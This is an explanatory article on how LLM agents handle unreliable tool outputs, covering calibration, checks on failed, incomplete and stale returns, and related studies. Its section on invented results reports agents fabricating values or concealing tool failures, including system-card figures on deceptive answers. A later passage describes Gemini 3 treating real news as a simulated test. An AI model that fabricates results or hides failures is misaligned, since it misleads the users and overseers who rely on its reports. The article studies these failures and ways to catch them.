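The log should also record what the tool returned before anything else acts on it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives this advice for language models used as components of larger systems, and adds that an estimate is only as good as its reference answers and the inputs behind it. For example, the reliability scores in *RSure-Agent* counted a call as good only if it ran normally, had a valid format and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. A correct return could therefore count against the tool if the model misread it, and a wrong return could count in its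 favour if the model ignored it. The scores measure how well the tool and the model work together, and may not carry over to another model.

An error rate is an average, so it can't show which of the tool's outputs are doubtful. Adding the same number to the entropy of every answer doesn't change their ranking, so it would not have improved the AUROC scores above. Separate rates for each kind of question, like those in *RSure-Agent*, can change the ranking.

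Repeating a call measures how much the tool's output varies, and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors. If a tool that answers yes-or-no questions is wrong on a random 10% of calls, the majority of three independent calls is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the tool is always wrong about the same 10% of questions, the three answers always agree and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. A cached page or a stuck sensor can produce this kind of repeated error. Outputs can also vary when the tool is working correctly, as when a share price moves between calls.

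Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that variation across whole runs mixes the model's uncertainty with randomness in the environment. To separate the two, a developer can hold the tool's output fixed and resample the model's answer, then hold the call fixed and repeat it. Some calls are unsafe to repeat, however. Lin, Lan and colleagues also point out that rerunning an agent that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment instead of measuring the same event again.

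Search tools often provide similarity scores, which can stand in for tool entropy, as they did in the Wikipedia test. These scores measure how closely a passage matches the query, not whether it is true. A page that wrongly names Albert II as the first animal in orbit matches the query about as well as one that names Laika. The scores can also overstate uncertainty, because five passages with equal scores produce the highest possible entropy even when they agree with each other.

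Of these methods, only the log of known answers can expose a tool that is consistently wrong, and only if the test questions cover the mistake. The developer needs readings from another thermometer to catch the stuck temperature sensor.

### Search raised confidence and code lowered it

Without an estimate of the tool's errors, an agent might just state its confidence after using the tool. The study by Xuan and colleagues mentioned earlier, which found that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, compared Qwen2.5-3B in three setups: without tools, with a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and code for mathematics problems.

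They averaged the confidence that the model stated on its wrong answers, using only questions that all three setups got wrong. This kept the set of questions the same even when accuracy differed between setups. The table gives this average, with accuracy on the full test in brackets.

| Test and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
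| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Search made the model more accurate overall but also more confident where it was still wrong. The researchers suggest that this happens because a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as enough checking even if the results are irrelevant. The study did not test this explanation directly. Code gives firmer feedback than search, although a program that runs can still produce a false result that an agent accepts.

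Search was used only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject may account for part of the difference between the two tools. Code lowered the model's confidence, but after training the model was still about 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers, which is far from calibrated.

Lin and colleagues observed a related rise in confidence over the course of a run. In 300 runs on HotpotQA, the agent's average stated chance of success at the first step was 49%, and 66% of the runs succeeded. Among the 256 runs that reached a third step, the average stated chance was 35 points higher, at 84%, while the success rate was only 2 points higher, at 68%.

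### Training the model to state its confidence

Xuan and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence with a different training reward. The agent gives a confidence q with each answer, and the reward depends on both:

Reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

Reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ control how much the agent's stated confidence affects its reward. With both set to 1, a right answer at 0.9 confidence receives 1.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. If the constants are equal and the agent has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p.

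An earlier reward, based on the Brier score (the squared difference between confidence and outcome), also favours honesty, but it gives zero to any answer stated with no confidence, whether right or wrong. An agent that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly receives p² on average under that reward, and p + p² under the new one with both constants at 1. The earlier reward therefore gives the agent little reason to get better at hard questions, since raising its chance of success from 5% to 10% gains only 0.0075, compared with 0.0575 under the new reward.

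The results fit this explanation. The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. On Natural Questions, ordinary search training left Qwen2.5-3B with an error of 0.528 and an accuracy of 43.1%. The Brier reward cut the error to 0.091 but also cut accuracy to 22.3%. The new reward gave an error of 0.303 with 45.5% accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions outside the training data, the new reward cut the error from 0.610 to 0.192 and raised accuracy slightly. The same method also cut the error with code, from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.687 to 0.519 on the harder AIME 2025 problems.

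Rescaling the model's stated confidence may achieve some of the improvement without the new reward. The researchers compared their method with a standard rescaling, but they fixed its strength in advance instead of fitting it to data. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy and cut calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, for answers given without retrieval. However, such a curve can't improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The new reward improved this ranking, raising AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.600 to 0.699.

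This kind of training teaches the model how often its answers are right with the tools it trained on, without separating the tool's errors from the model's. The researchers trained with a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, then switched to a live search service, and report that calibration was still better than after ordinary training. But the live service was a better tool, and the small model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 36.6% to 76.2%. They did not test a search engine that got worse after training, the case where learned confidence would be most likely to mislead.

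### Which methods measure the tool

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and listed tools and the environment as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside task ambiguity and gaps in the model's knowledge. They argue that calibrating the model or comparing several versions of it can't account for errors that arise outside the model. The table shows what the main groups of methods measure and what happens when a tool returns a plausible but false result.

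| Method | What it measures | Effect of a plausible false return |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own report | Stays high unless the model doubts the return |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model found its own words | May be high because the answer follows from the return |
| Repeated answers to one return | Agreement between the model's answers | The answers can all agree on the falsehood |
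| Several versions of the model | Disagreement between the versions | All versions read the same falsehood |
| Probes of the model's internal activity | Patterns that go with errors | Detected only if the activity reflects the fault |
| Scores for retrieved evidence | Relevance, or whether the evidence is enough to answer | Can pass if the falsehood is on topic |
| Running generated code against tests | The program's behaviour | Irrelevant to retrieved facts, but catches code errors that the tests cover |

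Only the last two rows measure something outside the model, and each covers part of the problem. CONFLARE, a method from the survey, uses held-out questions to set a similarity threshold so that a search keeps the supporting evidence with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The results can still include false passages, and the guarantee can weaken if the documents or questions change.

Methods that measure only the model's uncertainty can also become less reliable with training. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to its own decision to call a tool, answer directly, ask the user or admit it could not help. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, the proportion of cases they classed as wrong decisions with low uncertainty rose from 34.5%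 to 70.2%. Their remedy adds the model's uncertainty to the reward, but this is still uncertainty about the decision to call a tool, not about whether the tool's output is true.

Most methods in the survey combine all sources of uncertainty into one score, which makes it hard to choose a response. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) instead presents PROUR, a system that splits uncertainty about the next action into a part the user could resolve and a part that evidence from tools could resolve. PROUR then acts, asks the user or checks with a tool. This helps when the agent doesn't know which Springfield the user means, but if a weather service has a stuck sensor, it helps only if the agent checks a different source.

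## Spotting failed, incomplete and inconsistent returns

Many faults are visible in the return itself and can be caught without another call to a second source. An agent, or the software around it, can run five checks on a return before using it. The simplest takes a line of code, and the most demanding requires the model to compare the return with everything earlier in the run.

### Five checks on an order record

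Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that her new rug has a hole in it and that she wants to send her whole order back. The shop lets customers return delivered orders and cancel pending ones. The agent looks up her profile, which lists one payment card, card_5521, and then looks up the order. The correct record is:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | delivered |
| Items | lamp $45, rug $120, clock $35 |
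| Item count | 3 |
| Total | $200 |
| Payment method | card_5521 |

The simplest check is to read the status code and any error text. This catches a timeout, a refused login or a message such as "order not found". The check has to cover the body of the return as well as the code, since some tools return a success code and put the error in the body. Searching for the word "error" is too crude, because it would reject an order for a board game called "Trial and Error". The check also misses a wrong record that comes without an error message.

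The next check compares the fields and their types with the tool's schema, a written description of what the tool accepts and returns. A record fails if it has no total, if it has "[REDACTED]" where the total should be, or if its status isn't on the shop's list. Many tools describe only their inputs, so the developer may have to write down the expected output. A false value in the right form still passes, such as a status of "pending" for an order that isn't pending.

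A record can have every field and still be incomplete. If it lists only a lamp and a rug but gives an item count of 3, an item is missing. A total of $200 for items that add up to $165 suggests the same problem. These checks miss the problem if the tool calculates the count and total from the shortened list, because the record then has two items, a count of 2 and a total of $165. Text that stops before its closing bracket may also be incomplete, and so may a search that returns exactly 100 rows from a tool with a limit of 100.

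A range check catches a total of −$200, a $12,000 rug or a delivery date before the order date. Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject more genuine orders, such as a hotel's order for 60 lamps. A lamp priced at $54 instead of $45, with a matching total, passes any sensible limit.

The last check compares the record with what the run has already established. If the record gives card_7730 as the payment method, a program could catch the conflict by comparing it with the profile. A wrong status of "pending" is harder to catch. The customer never wrote "delivered", so the agent has to infer from the hole in the rug that it has arrived. If it doesn't, it may try to cancel the order instead of arranging a return. The check misses errors about anything the run hasn't covered, so an agent that skipped the profile has no reason to doubt card_7730.

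### The broken calculator

The broken calculator described earlier comes from *Tools Fail*, a 2024 paper that tested whether models notice silent faults. Sun and colleagues generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and put a false calculator result in the prompt. They made the result false by changing one digit, shifting the number's magnitude or flipping its sign. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, tended to copy the false result, sometimes with an invented justification. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below what the models achieved without a tool.

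The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. On an even mix of correct and incorrect results, with no warning that the tool could be wrong, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were right 92% of the time and the smaller Command-R was right 62% of the time. The larger models rejected most incorrect results even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Adding the warning made the smaller models reject many correct results too.

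Models were more likely to reject a result if more of its characters were wrong, and the size of the numerical error mattered much less. If the correct answer is 123, for example, this pattern makes a model more likely to reject 119, which differs in two characters, than −123, which is much further off but differs in only one. Rejection rates also dropped sharply for answers above a million. A range check written in code is therefore safer than relying on the model to spot errors.

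The calculator test used problems a model could solve alone, and it covered only the reply to a single prompt. Later studies use facts that only the tool can supply, such as an account balance. Some also follow agents through many steps and record whether they retry, find another route, admit failure or make something up. ToolFailBench, from 2026, also covers correct returns that contradict a model's prior knowledge. The arithmetic would be easy for current models, but Kraishan's 2026 experiments showed that silent faults are still a problem.

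### How surprising a return is

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for signs of a fault in the model's own probabilities at the moment a return arrives. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. It has 114 tasks and 16 tools, so at each step the agent has 17 possible actions: calling one of the tools or replying to the customer. The method works as follows:

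1. Replay the correct actions for a task up to an order lookup, so that every version of the task has the same history.
2. Keep the true order record in one version. In the others, replace it with an error message, a record with a false status or a record with a false payment identifier. The false values are valid in form, and each record has only one.
3. Measure how surprising the return is to the model given the tool's schema alone.
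4. Measure how surprising it is given the schema and the whole run so far, including the customer's request.
5. Subtract the first measurement from the second to get the gap.
6. Add the return to the conversation and read off the probability that the model gives to each of the 17 actions.
7. Compare every result with the result for the true record in the same task.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, averaged over its tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes):

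S₀(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | schema)

S₁(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | schema and run)

G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

Here x is the return, |x| is its length in tokens and G is the gap. Suppose the true order record has a surprise S₀ of 0.9 given the schema alone. Its surprise given the run, S₁, is only 0.3 because the run already contains the order number and the card, so the gap is −0.6. If the record contained card_7730 instead, S₀ might stay at 0.9 while S₁ rose to 0.5, which would bring the gap closer to zero, at −0.4. An error message is unlikely with or without the run, so it might have an S₀ of 3.0 and an S₁ of 2.9, a gap of −0.1.

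The researchers calculated the entropy of the 17 action probabilities, which can be at most log 17, or about 2.83 using natural logarithms. They also recorded the most likely action, the total probability of the two tools that reread information that can change, and the total probability of the seven tools that change data. Low entropy alone is ambiguous because a model may be as certain about cancelling the wrong order as about retrying a failed lookup.

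### Results on 53 retail tasks

The researchers ran the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 53 tasks that had a suitable order lookup. Some records had no field to falsify, so there are fewer cases with false values. The table's last column counts only cases in which, after seeing the true record, the model was not already almost certain of its next action.

| Altered return | Cases | More surprising given the schema | Larger gap | Most likely next action changed |
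|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 53 | 45 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 18 | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 | 6 of 20 |

Error messages were more surprising than the true record in every case. Their short length doesn't explain this, since scoring only the first token of each return gave the same separation. After an error message, the gap for the next return also rose in all 51 tasks that had one, although that return was identical in every version. This effect faded over the following calls.

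A false payment identifier fit the schema, but it raised the gap in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier was already in the conversation. The gap never rose in the other six cases, where the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details. A false status raised the gap in only 26 of 46 cases. Customers described the state of their orders in their own words, so the agent had to infer the conflict, sometimes using the shop's policy.

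The false status still changed the model's most likely action 15 times over the rest of the run. Nine of the new actions used a tool that changes data, and none used a tool that rereads information. After an error message, the most likely action changed 28 times, and 16 of the new actions used a rereading tool, usually to repeat the failed lookup. This makes sense if the model treats what it reads as true, because an error is a reason to look again, while a status of "pending" makes different actions appropriate.

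The false payment identifier never changed the most likely action, but this is weak reassurance because the 17 probabilities cover only which tool the agent calls. Refunds to card_7730 and card_5521 use the same tool, so the probabilities don't distinguish between them.

These results come from one small model, in one domain, with a single edit at one type of lookup. Larger models may be better at the inference that the false status required. The researchers kept the run on the benchmark's correct path regardless of the model's preferences, so they measured those preferences rather than completed mistakes. They tested total failures but not truncated records, and it is unclear whether a missing clock would raise either measure of surprise.

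Using the method in a live agent would be harder still. All the counts compare an altered return with the true one, but a live agent has only the return it received. It would need a threshold for surprise, which the study didn't set. Xu and colleagues also expect both kinds of signal to miss a misleading return that contradicts nothing in the run.

### Invented results after a failed call

Some agents that receive no usable data make up a result instead of saying so. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) treats this as part of a wider pattern in which agents conceal failure from the people they work for, and tests for that pattern with 200 tasks that involve problems such as broken tools.

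AI companies have tested whether their own models give deceptive answers when tools fail. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of two OpenAI models, both now old, in which the company disabled browsing tools or made them return error codes. OpenAI counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for the newer gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure.

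A related failure occurs when the model doesn't have the tool at all. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier Claude models often made up a tool call and its result and presented them as real. Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on avoiding this, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks.

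How a tool reports a failure strongly affects whether the model answers honestly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as having no access to balances. Across 688 questions, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. No answers were dishonest when the return had an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one, 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a return cut off before the value.

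The figure for redacted values needs careful interpretation because an answer that gives the account balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, though a user is much less likely to act on that than on an invented amount.

Kaynar and colleagues' tests with real files and databases gave a different ranking of faults. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, four agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer 17.3% of the time, with rates ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was highest for truncated data, at 38.3%. The two studies probably differ because Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value, so the model could see that it was missing, while Kaynar and colleagues often left enough rows to calculate a total, which was wrong.

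Errors also caused problems in the second study. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. Those tasks had several steps, which may have given agents other material to build an answer from.

In runs with a lasting fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers less often (7.0% of cases) than those that repeated it once or not at all (20.7%). When data was truncated or malformed, agents nearly always accepted the first return. Written reasoning seems to help them notice the problem, because the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% without it.

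### Checking the answer against the returns

If the agent misses a fault, software can still check its final answer. Kaynar and colleagues first had another language model judge whether answers were fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. They then moved most of the checking to code. Their program rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool return, and has the agent restate an answer that contains no value to check. It recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

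These checks, together with a second model that intervened after errors during the run, cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. In the rug example, they would catch a $200 refund that the agent made up after a failed lookup. But they would accept a $165 refund based on a record that omitted the clock, because that sum agrees with the data the agent received. On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the checks in code had no benefit without the language model's check.

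Sethi and colleagues had more success with a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The prompt listed nulls, redacted values and unreadable text as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can also read the line, and when the model reported a failure there, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. But every return in the test was unusable, so the results can't show how often the line would lead a model to reject good data.

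This kind of prompt also depends on the model recognising that something is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, the fabrication rate after denied access fell from 15% to 6%. When data was truncated, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it.

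## Spotting returns that are out of date

A stale return was once correct, so it usually has the right form and plausible values. Returns go stale in three ways, each with a different remedy.

The tool may return an old copy from a cache, as Claude's fetch tool probably did with Slack's table limits. Repeating the call doesn't help if every call returns the same copy, so the agent needs to bypass the cache or reach the source another way.

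The environment may also change after the agent reads it correctly. The old value stays in the agent's history, and the agent keeps using it until it calls the tool again.

Finally, the date on a page may not match its content, so an agent that relies on the date will misjudge how old the information is. All three cases differ from the one in which the model's own knowledge is older than the return.

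### Dates that don't match the page

The best measurements of unreliable dates come from forecasting research, where researchers often test models on past questions and so have to hide anything written after a cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked whether search engines' date filters do this. For 71% of 393 questions on Google and 81% of 389 on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter contained major information from after the cutoff. The causes included later edits to the page, boxes of related content and wrong metadata. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search result dated January 2024 that contains the October 2024 announcement of the Nobel Peace Prize.

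These studies looked for content newer than its date. They didn't measure how often old text appears under a recent date, which would be worse for an agent that needs current facts. But they show that a page's date may not apply to every sentence on it.

Reading the text for clues about its age helps but is error-prone. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, one model screened search results that had already passed a date filter, and a second model audited the screening. The auditor flagged 341 of 2,272 results as containing information from after the cutoff. The first model had caught 320 of these, but it had also removed 577 of the 1,931 results the auditor had not flagged. For example, it wrongly rejected a page about Dijon's typical climate because the page mentioned June 2025, which was after the cutoff, even though the page reported no actual weather from that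 month.

### A file that changes after the agent has read it

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an example of a file that changes after an agent has read it correctly. An agent that maintains an online shop reads a configuration file in which free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, although it now does.

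Under one definition, a return is stale if it is still in the agent's context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source now. An old copy from a cache isn't stale under this definition, because a second read would return the same text.

Their remedy is Concord, software that sits between the agent and its sources. It works as follows:

1. Concord records which source each return came from, which version of the source it showed and where it appears in the agent's context. For a file, the version is a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes when they do.
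2. When a source changes, Concord finds the returns that contain the changed part.
3. If the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in the agent's context with the new text. If the edit is large, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the source again.

In the shop example, the 100 in the agent's context would become 50 before the agent answered.

The researchers tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, with the supporting documents stored as local files. They altered a fact in a file before the agent read it and restored the original right after, so the agent had text that no longer matched the file. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed. The table shows the number correct when the files did change.

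| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread a file, and 6 of 22 when it didn't. Making the agent view the changes worked better but took more steps. Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than that method. Some of the correct answers without help may have come from training, since the restored text contained the true facts.

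Concord's perfect score depends on detecting every change. The tested version detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made to the shop's threshold using a separate text editor. It also doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text.

### When to read again

Many sources give no notice when they change, so the agent has to decide when to look again. Suppose a fact changes on average once every T, and a change is equally likely at every moment. The probability that the fact still holds after time t is then:

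P = exp(−t/T)

If acting on a stale value costs L and rereading costs c, the agent should reread once L × (1 − P) is greater than c. This happens when P falls below 1 − c/L. With a loss of 100 and a rereading cost of 1, the threshold is 0.99. For a fact that changes every 30 days on average, the agent should reread after:

t = −30 days × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.30 days, or about 7.2 hours

A fact that lasts a month on average is worth rereading after seven hours, because there is a 1% chance that it has changed by then. A 1% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 1, the same as the loss from rereading.

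The table shows how long an agent can wait before rereading, with the cost of rereading still at 1.

| Average time between changes | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 hours | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 30 days | 3.2 days | 7.2 hours | 43 minutes |
| 5 years | 192 days | 18 days | 1.8 days |

An agent can estimate T from the source's history. If the shop has changed its shipping threshold 12 times in the past year, T is about 30 days.

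The formula assumes a constant rate of change, so a fact that changed a minute ago is as likely to change in the next hour as one that has been stable for a year. Many facts don't change at a constant rate. If a shop updates its prices at midnight, an agent that read a price at 23:55 needs to read it again ten minutes later, while a price read at 00:05 should stay correct all day. A file that a colleague is working on may change ten times in an afternoon and then stay the same for months.

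The rule also treats changes that make no difference as if they mattered. For example, an order of 150 gets free shipping whether the threshold is 100 or 50, so a stale threshold would do no harm there.

A value's age counts from when it was last known to be true, which may be well before the agent received it. If a cache serves a day-old copy of a fact that changes every 30 days on average, P is already 0.967 when the copy arrives, below the 0.99 threshold. Rereading the same copy won't raise P.

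### Timestamps, versions and irreversible actions

To apply this rule, an agent needs to know how old each value is. The time of the tool call isn't always enough. A weather report that the agent fetches at 15:00 may contain a reading from 09:00, and the reading's age should count from 09:00.

An agent can use a version number to check whether a record has changed since it was read. Suppose a database gives each order a version number and raises it with every edit. If the agent read version 7 and the database still has version 7, the order is unchanged, however much time has passed. The agent has to get the current number from the live database, because a cached number may be as old as the cached record.

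The best time to reread is just before an action that the agent can't undo, because mistakes there do the most harm. For example, an agent that is about to cancel an order should first check that it hasn't shipped. Even then, the order could ship between the check and the cancellation. Some systems prevent this by accepting conditional requests. The agent asks the system to cancel the order only if it is still at version 7, and the system rejects the request if the order has moved to version 8.

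### Whether models account for elapsed time

Models are poor at judging when to call a tool again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. Some scenarios involve facts that hardly change, such as patent records, and others involve facts that can change within seconds, such as live auction prices. Each conversation includes a tool return and ends with a question that depends on it.

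The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different gaps before the final question. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fastest-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slowest. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people had a clear preference.

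A model's score is the average of how often it called a tool when people preferred a call and how often it answered directly when they preferred a direct answer. A model that always or never calls a tool scores 50%. The best score was just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

With timestamps, most models called tools more often, even in cases where people thought a call was unnecessary. Stating the elapsed time helped only a few models, by no more than 4%, so difficulty with subtracting dates doesn't explain the low scores. The Qwen3 models rarely took time into account, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. They may be using the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time.

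A short reminder to consider the elapsed time had little to no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in five small models, even on scenarios that weren't in the training data. However, the score measures agreement with people, who can also misjudge whether a fact is likely to have changed.

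### Misleading files and logs

Coding agents often work in folders that contain old notes, logs and instructions. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents check such material before acting on it. In one task, the agent has to choose the right address for exporting a report. According to an old note, /legacy-export works and /v2/export has failed, but the current registry lists /v2/export as the accepted route. In another task, a diagnostic script wrongly reports that the correct build setting has failed and recommends an older workaround. Every task includes evidence that would reveal the mistake if the agent looked for it.

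The main measure, the environmental misgrounding rate, is the percentage of scored runs in which the agent took the wrong action that the misleading evidence supported. Across 55 cases, each run five times on each of 14 combinations of a model and an agent program, the agents took the wrong action in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

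These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers put misleading evidence in every case and used each round's results to guide the next. They also aren't a rate for stale evidence alone, because EnvTrustBench's web page, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, lists outdated state as only one of five kinds of misleading evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the wrong action in the database migration tasks. In one run, it found a downloaded script that would have recorded a decision to go ahead with the migration. It read the script without running it, checked the current approval records and correctly held the migration back.

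Agent programs offer little protection against stale evidence. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source programs. All four could block risky commands, but none kept general records of how old its evidence was or forced the agent to verify evidence before relying on it.

### Outdated knowledge of tools and users

An agent's knowledge of its tools can also go out of date. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 28 tools meaningless names, so agents had to find out what each one did by trying it. Between tasks, they shuffled the names of seven tools without telling the agent. They counted a call as stale when the agent used a name that a shuffle had invalidated.

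Qwen 3.6 27B made the most stale calls, at 3.67 per task, compared with 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A low count isn't always a good sign, since GPT-5.4 Mini averaged only 0.02 but gave up early and solved no tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task despite its stale calls, but it needed an average of 194 actions for five tasks, compared with 116 when the names stayed the same. Some stale calls are hard to avoid because an agent finds out that a name has moved only by trying it.

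An agent can still use its knowledge of the old tool names to recover. If a name now runs a different tool that the agent recognises, the agent can try that tool's old name next, and repeat this until it finds the tool it needs. With a complete record of the old names, this takes at most six extra calls after a single shuffle. The agents generally searched through the names instead. Keeping notes between tasks reduced Qwen's stale calls to 2.05 per task but raised those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

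Notes about users can become outdated even if the user never directly contradicts them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the full conversation history and got 55.2% of the questions right. When both remarks concerned the same fact, as in this example, it scored 92% on direct questions about whether the old information still held. It scored only 30% on questions that took the old information for granted.

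The researchers' system, CUPMEM, decides which old notes to retire or replace whenever new information arrives. Using GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. On ordinary requests that depended on the new information without mentioning it, CUPMEM scored 32% when both remarks concerned the same fact and 43% when a change in one fact affected another.

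## When live observations are later than the model's training data

People often use a model for months or years after its training data ends. An accurate tool output about something that happened in that time can contradict what the model learned, so the model may take it for an error, a joke or a test. This is the reverse of a stale tool output, because the model's information is out of date rather than the tool's.

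### How far behind a model is

Suppose a company releases a model 8 months after its training cutoff, and people use it for 18 months. The model is 8 months behind on its first day of use and 26 months behind on its last. If use stays constant, the average gap is (8 + 26)/2, or 17 months. If use falls steadily to zero as people move to newer models, the average gap is 14 months.

When a model can't check the date, the year it assumes should depend on when people are likely to be using it. If a model's training data ends in January 2025 and people use it from October 2025 through March 2027, assuming the year is 2025 would be right for 3 of those 18 months, while assuming 2026 would be right for 12.

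### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting. Once it had live information, it accepted that the year was 2025 and apologised.

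Some doubt was reasonable while the model was offline, since its only evidence came from a user who might have been joking. But being certain that it was still 2024 was a mistake, because people can only use a model after its training data ends.

Models have not always accepted recent material as real. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning called the text a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

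In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to find out who led the US Department of War and correctly answered Pete Hegseth, although its reasoning described the news results, dated 2026, as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" but planned to answer from them anyway. It counted the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

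### Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

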